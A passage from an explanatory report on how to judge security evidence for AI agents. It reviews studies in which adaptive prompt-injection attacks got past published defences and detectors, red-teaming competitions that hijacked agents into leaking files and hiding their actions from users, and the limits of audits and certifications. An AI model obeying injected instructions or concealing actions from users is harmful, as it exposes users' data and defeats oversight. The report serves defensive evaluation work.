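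Keeping a defence secret may not protect it much. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested MELON, a defence that runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's and flags any tool call that appears in both runs. On one open model, an automated attacker succeeded in 76% of test cases when it knew nothing about MELON, and in 95% when it had full knowledge of MELON's paper and code.

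### What the evaluator has to state

"Our gateway withstood adaptive attacks" means little unless the company also describes the attackers:

- *Knowledge*: did they have the design, the rules and the current approved list, or did they only suspect that some filter existed?
- *Access*: what could they observe after each try? Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can inspect a model's internals, attackers who get the probabilities behind its output, and attackers who get only the output. Someone who mails the company from outside gets even less, since they may learn only whether a file arrives.
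- *Budget*: how much working time, computing time and prize money did they have?
- *Attempts*: how many tries did they get at each test case, and does the reported rate count successful tries or test cases that fell at least once?

Nasr and colleagues argue against limiting the attacker's budget, because they want to know whether a defence works, not how expensive it is to break. They don't consider a defence secure in the way that good encryption is if an attacker can break it in a day on a cluster of rented processors. A company may still care about the cost, since a thief won't spend $10,000 to steal a price list worth $500, and someone may notice an attack that takes 400 strange emails. In that case, the company should claim that the control makes attacks expensive, and say how expensive.

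### Twelve defences, attacked again

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their developers' own tests. Three add wording to the prompt, three train the model on known attacks, four are detectors, and two rely on a secret that the attacker supposedly doesn't have. Two of the 12 are meant to stop users from getting harmful information out of a model, so they are less relevant to agents.

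For eight of the defences, the researchers used 80 cases from AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office tasks. In each case, a search program proposed an attack text, ran it against the defended agent, scored the result and used the score to propose better texts. It could query the agent up to 800 times. The researchers also checked by hand that the attacks scored as successful had actually worked.

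The results below are for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack is AgentDojo's standard attack, and the last column gives the median number of queries across successful searches.

| Defence | Utility | Success of the fixed attack | Cases in which the search succeeded | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
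| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor (detector) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI (detector) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| MELON (second run) | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard (detector) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

MELON and PIGuard would both look perfect if tested only on the fixed attack. Against the adaptive search, MELON prevented 11% of the attacks that worked without it. PIGuard prevented 29%, but utility fell from 74% to 39%.

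The eighth defence, MetaSecAlign, is a model trained to resist injections. Its developers had reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, but the search succeeded in 96% of cases. The other four defences needed different tests, and three of these defences failed in at least 96% of attempts or cases. Against the fourth, Data Sentinel, the attacker could make the model do a different task with over 80% accuracy. Because the tests differed, the percentages can't be used to rank the 12 defences.

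The results were less one-sided with GPT-5 Mini. The fixed attack never worked on it, even with no defence, so a benchmark using that attack would have found no successful attacks for a defence to prevent. The search succeeded in 75% of cases without a defence, 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would have raised these rates too, but they didn't test this.

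The researchers also held a competition with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants, who could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls but didn't know whether a defence was in place. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison somewhat overstates human performance, because it counts hundreds of people as a single attacker. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the program.

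A control can fail by this standard and still stop most attempts. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its thinking mode, 11.1% of participants' submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it, so MELON prevented about 96% of the harm, counted by submissions. In another scenario, the success rate rose from 12.8% without a detector to 32.5% with one. The detector is very unlikely to have caused that increase, so differences in participants' skill and effort must affect these rates a lot.

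Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having against unsophisticated attackers. But they conclude that no experiment can prove a defence robust. An experiment can at most fail to break the defence, and how convincing that result is depends on how much effort went into the attack.

### NIST's hijacking experiments

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar gap earlier, when it tested a model's own resistance with no separate control. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which CAISI first published in January 2025, describes tests of an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model resisted the attacks already in AgentDojo much better than its predecessor did, and the strongest of those attacks succeeded 11% of the time.

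CAISI then had its staff and testers from the UK AI Security Institute develop attacks for this model using a random subset of AgentDojo's office tasks. They measured the results on tasks they had held back, since an attack developed on 20 tasks might work only on those 20. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the three other AgentDojo settings, so an attacker might not need to know the details of the company's mailbox.

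CAISI added more serious goals, such as running a program from an unknown website or sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger, and often got the agent to pursue them. It recommends reporting success separately for each goal. An average gives a harmless email to a stranger the same weight as the theft of all those files.

### Two competitions

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, has run two large public competitions that are easy to confuse. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, and Gray Swan (2025) published that competition's prize figures and dates. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the second.

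| | First competition | Second competition |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 8 March to 6 April 2025 | Three weeks |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | About 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Harmful behaviours | 44 | 41 |
| Prizes | $171,800 | $40,000 |

The second dealt only with indirect prompt injection. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that participants hijacked each of the 13 models at least once. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

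In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent also hid its actions from the user. Leaking a company's price list harms the company even if the agent tells the user, so the rate of harmful actions, including those the agent disclosed, is more relevant. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, that rate was about 16%, nearly twice the headline figure.

Participants could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger. Real attackers usually know less, so Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. That seems right with respect to what attackers know, but the rates are averages over 464 people of very different ability. A few skilled participants had an outsized influence on the results, and a team of only such people would probably have done better.

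The researchers later ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on the others, depending on the model. None of the attacks developed against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. So practising on a weak model may not help much against a strong one, but an attack that works on the strongest model threatens nearly all the others. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues take this as a reason to add controls outside the model.

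### What repeated attempts do

An attacker who can send one email can usually send a hundred. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (the report published with the model) gives attack success rates after one, ten and a hundred attempts on a benchmark that Gray Swan built from attacks collected on its competition platform. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports these rates as 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0%.

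If every attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rate would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The observed rates are lower because some test cases are much harder than others. If case i has its own probability pᵢ, the expected rate after k attempts is the average of

1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

over all the cases. This average is always below the figure for equal odds, unless all the pᵢ are the same or k is 1. The easy cases fall early, and further attempts on them add nothing, while the hard cases go on resisting.

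A simple mixture of cases comes close to the published numbers. Suppose each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63 of every 100 cases and never succeeds in the other 37. The overall success rate is then 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after a hundred. Other mixtures would also fit, and we can't tell from the data whether the other 37 cases are safe or whether an attack would succeed after a thousand attempts. But if the company's assistant resembled the 63 vulnerable cases, an attacker with a hundred attempts would almost certainly succeed, and the overall figure of 63% would be far too low an estimate of the risk.

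Narisetty and colleagues attribute the three Opus 4.5 figures to adaptive tests of coding agents, but Anthropic's card shows that they come from a fixed set of attacks, chosen because they work on many models. The adaptive coding test is separate and had lower rates. Other published results show the same pattern of uneven odds:

| Model and test | One attempt | After repeated attempts | With equal, independent odds |
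|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five attacker goals, CAISI | 57% | 80% after 25 | Over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, adaptive attacks on coding, standard thinking | 0.7% | 17.5% after 200 | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, extended thinking | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

The Opus 4.6 row comes from VentureBeat, which also reports that no attack on that model succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. In the graphical interface, the attack success rate fell from 78.6% to 57.1% with Anthropic's safeguards switched on. Both percentages would fit a test with 14 scenarios, where attacks succeeded in 11 without the safeguards and eight with them. If so, the improvement amounts to three scenarios. In the corresponding Opus 4.5 card, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly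 worse with safeguards (92.9%) than without them (85.7%), which would be a difference of one scenario.

A larger test gives better evidence that added safeguards can help. Anthropic ran the same automated attacker against Opus 4.5 in a browser, with at least 2,200 attempts in each condition. The attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with the new ones, which include a detector. The new safeguards cut the success rate by more than 80%, and the old ones cut it by about 5%.

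Models have improved a lot since Opus 4.5. Schneier (2026) quotes figures for Opus 5 from July 2026 in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. On the same benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 5.5% of cases against Opus 4.8, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. By the 3/n rule, the true success rate in similar scenarios could still be as high as 2.3%, or higher if the scenarios resemble one another. Anthropic has since released newer models.

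Some of the improvement may be specific to the kind of attack in the benchmark. After its second competition, Gray Swan gave each participating lab the attacks on that lab's models, to help make the models more robust. A model trained on such attacks will probably do better on similar ones, but a new style of attack could still get through, as one did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Are fixed rules a harder target?

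All 12 of the defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked depend on how a model responds to the attacker's text. To get past a detector, an attacker needs wording that it misclassifies, and there are endless ways to word an instruction. The gateway checks actions against rules regardless of wording, so the attacker has to find a harmful action that the rules allow, such as the help-desk trick, or a route that the gateway doesn't check. There are far fewer of these gaps than possible wordings, and engineers can close them one by one.

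Narisetty and colleagues cite the precedent of web forms, where for years attackers typed in database commands and some websites ran them. Developers solved this with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the command before the user's text goes in, rather than by getting better at recognising malicious input. Ordinary language has no such structure to fix, so Narisetty and colleagues want the separation between instructions and data enforced outside the model.

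The argument is good, but it leaves out the parts of many deterministic controls that depend on a model's or a person's judgment. A language model writes and updates Progent's rules. CaMeL fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads untrusted text, but it may ask the user to approve a doubtful step. An attacker who knows this would target the model that writes the rules or the user who approves the step.

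Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar systems out of their tests. Their attacks would have failed in most of the test cases, because the attacker's text couldn't change the agent's plan. This supports the design for those tasks, but it is little evidence about how the design handles tasks in which the agent must act on requests in an email. Nasr and colleagues recommend using tasks like these in future tests, and note that fixed-plan defences suit only a limited set of tasks and reduce utility.

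Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with an adaptive attack. Their agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on eight legitimate tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings. They paired each task with every attacker goal and ran everything three times. The attack presented the harmful action as a routine step that somebody had already authorised, to try to get the model that updates Progent's rules to allow it.

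| Setting | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent stopped most of the standard attacks, and the adaptive attack did no better on average. The researchers call this "consistent with" the hypothesis that deterministic controls are a harder target, but say it doesn't establish it. Their caution is justified, because the 2.6% may be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence. The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one on Slack, probably because the milder wording meant to fool the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey.

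The researchers did not run the adaptive attack with Progent switched off, which would have helped to settle whether Progent holds against it. The Workspace figures have a similar problem, because the model ignored the standard attack there even without Progent.

Progent also reduced the agent's utility under the standard attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and an agent that gets less done has fewer chances to do harm. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools for agents on the same principle as Progent, so they have a commercial interest in the hypothesis, though they state the limits of their result plainly.

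The contrast with the 12 defences is also weaker than it first looks, because the attackers made such different efforts:

| | Search by Nasr and colleagues | Adaptive test by Narisetty and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tries per case | Up to 800, each using feedback from earlier ones | One fixed template, in three repeated runs |
| Agent's model | Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini | Qwen2.5-7B |
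| Same kind of attack with the defence off | Yes | No |

Narisetty and colleagues found no standardised, independent adaptive evaluation of this class of defences. Progent's developers attacked its rule-writing model themselves, using GPT-4o, and attack success stayed between about 0.5% and 4.2%. The AgentDyn benchmark later tested Progent and CaMeL on harder tasks and exposed problems with choosing policies and blocking too much, but harder tasks don't show how well the defences hold against an attacker who adapts.

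In a proposed protocol for testing adaptive attacks, the attacker knows the policy, can optimise the attack text, and may also target the people who approve actions. Evaluators would measure attack success and utility, and count how often the system asks the user for approval. The proposal's top priority for the next experiment is an attack that uses only actions the policy already allows.

For the company's gateway, such a test could start with the approved list. The testers would get the list, the rules and a copy of the agent, and first develop attacks that work with the gateway off. They would then have, say, two weeks and 800 tries per task to get a dummy file to an address they control, using only approved recipients. Some tasks should stay hidden from them until the end. The company should publish the success rate by number of tries and the number of tasks in which an attack succeeded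 at least once.

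## What do independent tests and certificates show?

ThirdKey AI tested its own product, and the researchers who ran the adaptive attack on Progent work for a firm that sells similar tools. Buyers would rather rely on evaluators with nothing to gain, so vendors advertise independent tests, audits and certificates. However, an evaluator can be independent in some respects but not others.

Suppose the firm that makes the company's gateway hires a laboratory to test it. The laboratory runs every attack itself and reports the results honestly. But the vendor supplied a version that isn't on sale yet, asked for tests of email only, and kept the right to withhold the report. To judge the result, a buyer needs to know five things:

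1. *Who chose the version and settings?* The vendor might submit a gateway with rules so strict that real customers would switch them off.
2. *Who wrote the test?* Someone who knows the gateway well can leave out the attacks it misses.
3. *Who paid?* A laboratory that wants repeat business has a reason not to upset the vendor.
4. *Who ran it?* If the vendor's engineers did, the laboratory may only have checked their paperwork.
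5. *Who could stop publication?* If the vendor could, buyers will mostly see good results.

Vendors often pay for these tests because buyers rarely do, and that doesn't make a result wrong. A vendor's right to withhold a report is probably worse, because it can distort what buyers see even if every laboratory does honest work.

### Tests, audits and laboratory evaluations

In a product test, a tester sends the gateway both attacks and legitimate work and counts the results. An audit examines an organisation's controls, mostly through documents, settings and interviews. The best-known audit for software services is SOC 2, which follows criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A vendor that hosts the gateway for its customers describes its system and the controls it has chosen to meet the criteria, and an accounting firm then gives an opinion on them.

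According to BriefGlance's *Voltaire's SOC 2 Audit Sets New Security Bar for AI in Insurance*, a Type 1 SOC 2 report covers the controls at a single point in time, while a Type 2 report covers how well they operated over a period, typically several months. Suppose the vendor requires two engineers to approve every change to the gateway's software. In a Type 1 audit, the auditor checks that this rule makes sense and is in place on, say, 30 June. In a Type 2 audit, the auditor also picks some of the changes made since January and looks for both approvals.

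Checking a sample can miss problems. If 5% of the changes lacked a second approval, a random sample of 25 would have about a 28% chance (0.95²⁵) of missing them all. Type 2 is still much better evidence than Type 1, because many rules that look good on paper are not followed in practice. The report also lists the exceptions the auditor found, which are worth reading because an auditor can give a favourable opinion despite some exceptions.

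Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating products. The vendor writes a *security target*, which names the product's exact version and configuration, the threats it should resist, the assumptions about its surroundings and the security functions it provides. A licensed laboratory examines the product against this document, and a national authority reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. The assumptions can matter more than the certificate. Windows 2000 was certified in 2002 against requirements meant for well-managed organisations whose users weren't hostile, and few computers connected to the internet were used in those conditions.

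FIPS 140-3 is a still narrower US government standard that covers cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt data and handle keys. An accredited laboratory tests the module, and NIST and its Canadian partner validate the results. If the gateway uses a validated module to encrypt its log, the vendor can truthfully advertise "FIPS-validated encryption" even if nobody has tested whether the gateway blocks anything.

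| Evaluation | What a buyer of the gateway can infer | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Product test | How often this version stopped these attacks in these settings | Other attacks, versions and settings |
| SOC 2 Type 1 | The vendor had suitable controls in place on one date | Whether staff follow them |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | The controls mostly operated over the period | Whether they, or the gateway, stop an attacker |
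| Common Criteria | The named version provides the functions in its security target, as far as the laboratory checked | Threats and settings outside the target |
| FIPS 140-3 | The module implements approved encryption and protects its keys to a stated level | Everything else the gateway does |

Laboratories can also miss flaws that are within the scope of their tests. In 2017 researchers found that a widely used software library from the chipmaker Infineon generated weak encryption keys. Devices containing the library had passed testing under both Common Criteria and FIPS 140-2, the predecessor of FIPS 140-3.

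Products can score much higher on compliance than on resisting attacks, even within one test. SecureIQLab (2026), a testing laboratory, ran more than 4,500 attacks against 12 cloud firewalls. The products averaged 94.3% on compliance, which covered regulatory and policy requirements, and 48.7% on defence against advanced evasion, which includes ways of disguising an attack. These are ordinary network firewalls, and the averages don't show whether the most compliant products also did best against evasion. But a buyer who looked only at the compliance scores would have overestimated how well the group resisted evasion.

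### SecureIQLab's test of AI firewalls

SecureIQLab has also planned a test of AI firewalls, products that inspect the text going into and out of a model. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), the plan for the test, names 18 products under consideration. One is Google's Model Armor, which the automated search by Nasr and colleagues got past in 90% of cases. The plan has 32 scenarios:

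| Group | Scenarios | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 8 | Instructions hidden in outside content |
| Output | 13 | A harmful database command written by the model |
| Retrieval | 3 | A poisoned document in the company's knowledge base |
| False positives | 8 | Staff training material that discusses prompt injection |

The false-positive scenarios cover mistakes that would make the company's mail assistant nearly useless. In one, the firewall must not flag an invoice number as a password. In another, it must let through a long contract that someone wants summarised.

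The attack scenarios are less relevant to agents. The plan excludes standalone firewalls for agents and for MCP, the protocol that connects agents to tools, so the company's gateway would probably not qualify. One scenario tests whether a product prevents unsafe tool use after an attacker has manipulated the model's output, but SecureIQLab specifies that this does not evaluate full agent systems.

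Its scoring also combines blocking and logging, which a buyer should see separately. A product gets 100% for an attack that it blocks and logs, 75% for one that it only blocks, 25% for one that it only logs, and nothing for one that it misses. A firewall that blocks every attack but logs none therefore scores 75%. If all the attacks have equal weight, so does a firewall that blocks and logs two thirds of them and only logs the rest, even though it lets a third of the attacks through. AMTSO's draft rules for agent security products ask testers to report prevention and detection separately.

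In the plan, "baseline configuration" means the vendor's recommended default settings. The plan does not describe a run with the firewall switched off, so it is unclear how SecureIQLab would treat attacks that the model refuses on its own.

The plan does well on independence. SecureIQLab wrote the test, selects the products, and runs and pays for the testing. Vendors give feedback on the configuration and have two weeks to dispute their results, and any change in scoring applies to all products. Afterwards, SecureIQLab earns money by selling vendors the right to use their results in marketing. A vendor that scores well is more likely to buy this right than one that scores badly. This gives the laboratory little reason to favour any particular vendor, but it might have a reason to prefer tests in which many products do well.

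Vendors can ask SecureIQLab not to publish a result if the product is out of scope, if it isn't generally available, or if publication "would not serve the public interest". The last ground is vague, and vendors can apply until the end of the dispute phase, by which time they have seen their scores. SecureIQLab decides whether to withhold the result. If it does, it would list the product as "Tested, not published", so readers would know that a result existed.

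The plan set publication for 20 July 2026, and SecureIQLab (2026) promised results before Black Hat USA, a security conference held in August. No results appear to have been published by early December. The plan allowed for delays while vendors fix problems, among other reasons, so the delay is not evidence that the products did badly, but there is no evidence yet from this test of how well they work.

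The nearest published figures are for a different kind of product, web application firewalls. SecureIQLab's *Cloud WAAP Solutions Near Ceiling on Legacy Attacks* reports a test of 12 of them that included some attacks on language models. Nine of the 12 scored 100% on prompt injection, and the lowest scored 35%. Four products made no mistakes on 1,452 legitimate web requests, while one wrongly blocked or flagged 275 (18.9%).

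SecureIQLab separately scored how products handled 35 legitimate requests to language models. By the 3/n rule, a product that handled all 35 correctly could still have a false positive rate of about 9% on such requests, which is far too high for an assistant that works all day. The language-model results don't count towards the product's overall security score. A vendor could therefore advertise a high overall score for a firewall that let most prompt injections through.

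### AIUC-1 combines an audit with tests

AIUC-1 is a certification for individual AI agents, launched in 2025 by a startup called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). It is closer to the company's problem than the firewall test, because it covers unauthorised actions by agents as well as prompt injection. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, counts more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. To get the certificate, a vendor goes through roughly these steps:

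1. The vendor decides which agent to certify and picks an auditor from the firms AIUC has accredited.
2. The auditor collects evidence. Sensiba (2026), one of these firms, describes a review of production code, configuration and logs.
3. AIUC attacks the agent itself, using thousands of adversarial prompts.
4. AIUC issues the certificate and repeats its technical tests every quarter between annual audits.

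This design is better than an audit alone because someone tries to make the agent misbehave. According to Schellman (2026), the first accredited auditor, AIUC bases its attack scenarios on real incidents. Schellman checks its part of the evidence separately, but AIUC runs the attacks.

KPMG (2026) reports that one of its platforms went through more than 900 technical tests, covering topics from hallucinations to prompt injection. Suppose 200 of those tests were prompt injection attacks and every attack failed. By the same rule, the true success rate of such attacks could still be as high as 1.5%. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI tools to auditors, says its certificate validates that its agents "operate safely" in high-stakes work. Tests on this scale cannot support such a broad claim.

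The vendor also has a lot of freedom over the scope because, as Zeltser points out, AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent". The vendor decides what counts as one, including which tools and data flows belong to it. The maker of a mail assistant could certify a version that only drafts replies, then sell one under the same name that also creates public links. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. A vendor can also meet some controls on safety and society with documents alone, so those controls deserve a closer look.

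In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a partnership. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the two organisations describe their certification as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes the certification as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1. These fit together reasonably well because SOC 2 covers the vendor's organisation and AIUC-1 covers the agent.

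The AICPA also brings in accountants, who have conflict-of-interest rules. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* emphasises that a strict licensing regime oversees their objectivity and independence. Those rules can make it harder for an auditor to please a client, but they don't separate AIUC's own roles. In November, after the partnership was announced, Sensiba still described AIUC as both the accrediting body and the company that conducts the technical tests.

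### Can the insurer keep the certifier honest?

AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance for AI agents. Zeltser cites a critic, Zack Korman, who argues that this creates conflicts of interest at every step. If AIUC fails an agent, it disappoints a paying customer and may lose an insurance sale. It also accredits the auditors, so an auditor who thinks the technical tests are too easy has little reason to complain. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before 2008, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and inflated ratings contributed to the financial crisis.

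AIUC's founders reply that insuring the agents they certify gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would bear the losses directly. Rating agencies had no such stake in the bonds they rated. Underwriters Laboratories is also an encouraging precedent. It began testing electrical equipment in the 1890s with money from fire insurers, who wanted to know which equipment caused fires. But the laboratory didn't sell the insurance, so its testers had less to gain from a sale than AIUC does.

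Whether the reply works depends on how much of the loss AIUC actually bears. Let G be what AIUC earns by certifying a weak agent, and D the extra losses to expect from the weakness. If q is the chance that the agent's owner buys AIUC's insurance, and r the share of each loss that AIUC pays itself, being too lenient costs AIUC more than it earns only if

q × r × D > G.

Suppose AIUC earns $50,000 from the agent, and the weakness adds a 2% yearly chance of a $5 million loss, so D is $100,000. If every customer buys insurance and AIUC bears the whole loss, leniency has an expected cost of $100,000, which is more than AIUC earns. If only a third of customers buy insurance and AIUC passes 80% of each loss on to other insurers, the expected cost falls to about $6,700. Startups that sell insurance often have larger insurers carry most of the risk. Schellman's and Sensiba's announcements don't include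 q or r, so an outsider can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

Even an insurer that bears every loss may not need a strict certificate, because it can certify a weak agent and charge more for it, as long as it knows the risk. In that case AIUC would have accurate information that the buyer lacks. Many losses also never lead to a claim. For example, AIUC pays nothing if an agent leaks a customer's price list and nobody notices.

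Korman's objection is limited too, because a conflict of interest is a reason to check the results but doesn't show that AIUC's tests are easy or that it has passed agents it should have failed. SecureIQLab also writes and runs its own tests. AIUC could answer much of the objection by publishing its share of losses and how many agents fail at the first attempt, and by letting an outside laboratory rerun a random sample of its tests. For now the objection seems stronger than the reply, because outsiders can see the conflict but not the stake that is supposed to offset it.

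### What NCC Group assessed in the FIOR gateway

FIOR, a UK company, sells a gateway that identifies AI agents, limits their permissions and blocks unauthorised actions. In November 2026 it announced that the security firm NCC Group had assessed the product using a method from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. NCC Group evaluated 72 claims, found none unmet and had doubts about one, according to Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment*.

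The NCSC's method examines how well a connected product protects itself against common cyberattacks, so most, and perhaps all, of the 72 claims are not about whether the gateway can stop an agent. According to Kannath of CGI, another firm with an approved laboratory, the method covers a product's development, its design and functionality, and its management throughout its life. It breaks each part down into claims, arguments and evidence. For example, a vendor might claim that only it can issue updates, argue that every update carries a digital signature, and include in its evidence a record of the gateway rejecting an unsigned one.

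The assessors review the vendor's evidence and grade each claim as met, unmet, in doubt or resting on an assumption. For FIOR, the claims covered secure development, the build environment, distribution, vulnerability handling, support, usability, data protection and logging. Biometric Update states that the process doesn't test whether every advertised security function works or whether the product stops all malicious behaviour by agents. So the assessment doesn't show that the gateway correctly enforces the 45 or more kinds of constraint it offers, or that an agent can't bypass the gateway through a public link.

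The method was also designed for general use. The NCSC's *Cyber Resilience Testing Assurance Principles and Claims v1.0* (2025) is meant for any connected product, and an operating system has gone through the process. The system's maker, Becrypt (2026), describes the claims as tailored to the product and its use, so a few of FIOR's 72 claims may cover how the gateway controls agents. But most of the 72 apply to any connected product, so together they provide little evidence about prompt injection.

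NCC Group's assessment is still useful as evidence on Anderson's second condition for a reference monitor, which is that nobody it restrains can tamper with it. A gateway won't protect anyone if an attacker can take over its update system, however good its rules are. The findings provide little evidence on whether the gateway checks every action or makes the right decisions. They also assume a "commodity threat", which roughly means attackers who use widely available tools, so they don't cover a determined attacker who has studied the gateway.

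The assessors' only doubt was whether people with disabilities could install, use and maintain the product securely, which is a real problem but has little to do with leaks. Buyers may care more that the assessment report documents outgoing connections to a system that FIOR hosts, although FIOR says that no information leaves the customer's organisation. An audit summary or a badge would not have revealed these connections. The report doesn't specify what data they carry, so Biometric Update concludes that FIOR's claim needs clarification.

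The answers to the five questions about independence are mixed. The NCSC wrote the method and approves the laboratories. Vendors hire the laboratory, as NCC Group's *Strengthening cross domain product assurance* describes for another customer. They also supply the evidence. The findings apply only to version 26.2 of the gateway.

The NCSC's scheme has no pass or fail, and a completed assessment is not a certification. Products that complete one may still carry the label "Cyber Resilience Assessed", and Becrypt announced that its operating system had been "successfully evaluated". A buyer could easily take either phrase to mean the product had passed.

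### How accurate results can mislead

Suppose the company's gateway really stops 90% of a certain kind of attack, and a laboratory tries 50 of them. By luck alone, the gateway will stop at least 48 (96%) in about 11% of such tests. Now suppose the vendor hires five laboratories and publishes only the best result. The chance that the published figure is 96% or higher is

1 − (1 − 0.11)⁵ ≈ 0.45.

The buyer is misled because four of the reports are missing, even though nobody has lied or made a mistake and each laboratory could defend its report.

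A vendor can get a similar effect by quoting selected parts of one published test. SecureIQLab's test of cloud firewalls had 59 attack categories, along with scores for compliance, operation and performance, so many products will have a perfect score somewhere. In its *SECUREIQLAB REPORT*, Palo Alto Networks highlights two scores of 100% and says it was one of "only eight" vendors to pass the resiliency evaluation. SecureIQLab tested 12 vendors. F5 describes itself as one of six vendors in the top tier of the web firewall test, which also had 12 products, so half were rated "leaders".

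Vendors can also choose which rivals to compare themselves with and how to express the difference. Akamai's *Compare WAAP vendor efficacy data in this 2025 report* (2025) compares its results with those of Amazon, Cloudflare and Microsoft, and states that Akamai beat Cloudflare by 40% in security efficacy. That could be a relative difference, such as 84% against 60%, or a difference in percentage points, such as 90% against 50%. Akamai also reports the highest overall score of all the products tested, so the comparison doesn't leave out a better product, though it may leave out one that was nearly as good and much cheaper.

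The vendor's choice of scope can have a larger effect than any of this. If the company's gateway checks only mail, it might score 100% on a test confined to mail, but it would then score 25% on a test with equal numbers of attacks on all four routes out. Sometimes the tester's rules permit this choice. NSS Labs, another testing firm, tests each AI security product on the features its vendor has publicly documented. This is fair to specialised products, since nobody should mark down a mail gateway for failing to inspect web pages. But a vendor can avoid a test it expects to fail by not documenting the feature, and the buyer then has to notice which results are missing.

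Vendors can also choose which public tests to enter. Poireault (2026), in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*, reports that CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos have joined a programme run by SE Labs, while the evaluations run by the nonprofit MITRE face changes. The vendors may have good reasons for this, but a vendor's strong results are weaker evidence if it could leave any programme where it did badly.

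Registering tests in advance helps outsiders notice when a report is missing. AMTSO publishes the test plan and planned publication date for tests that follow its standard, which shows that SecureIQLab's results on AI firewalls are overdue. When a vendor commissions a test privately and dislikes the outcome, there is usually no public record of the test. The company could ask its gateway's vendor to list every outside test of the product in the past two years, including unpublished ones, and make the list's accuracy a term of the contract.

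## Have established security standards been shown to reduce harm?

AI agents are too new for anyone to have long records of what their controls prevent. But companies have used ordinary cybersecurity controls, such as firewalls, software updates and password rules, for decades, and insurers have sold cover against cyber losses since the 1990s. That should be long enough to find out whether organisations with these controls suffer less harm than they would have without them, which is the last of the six claims about the company's gateway.

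### Cyber Essentials

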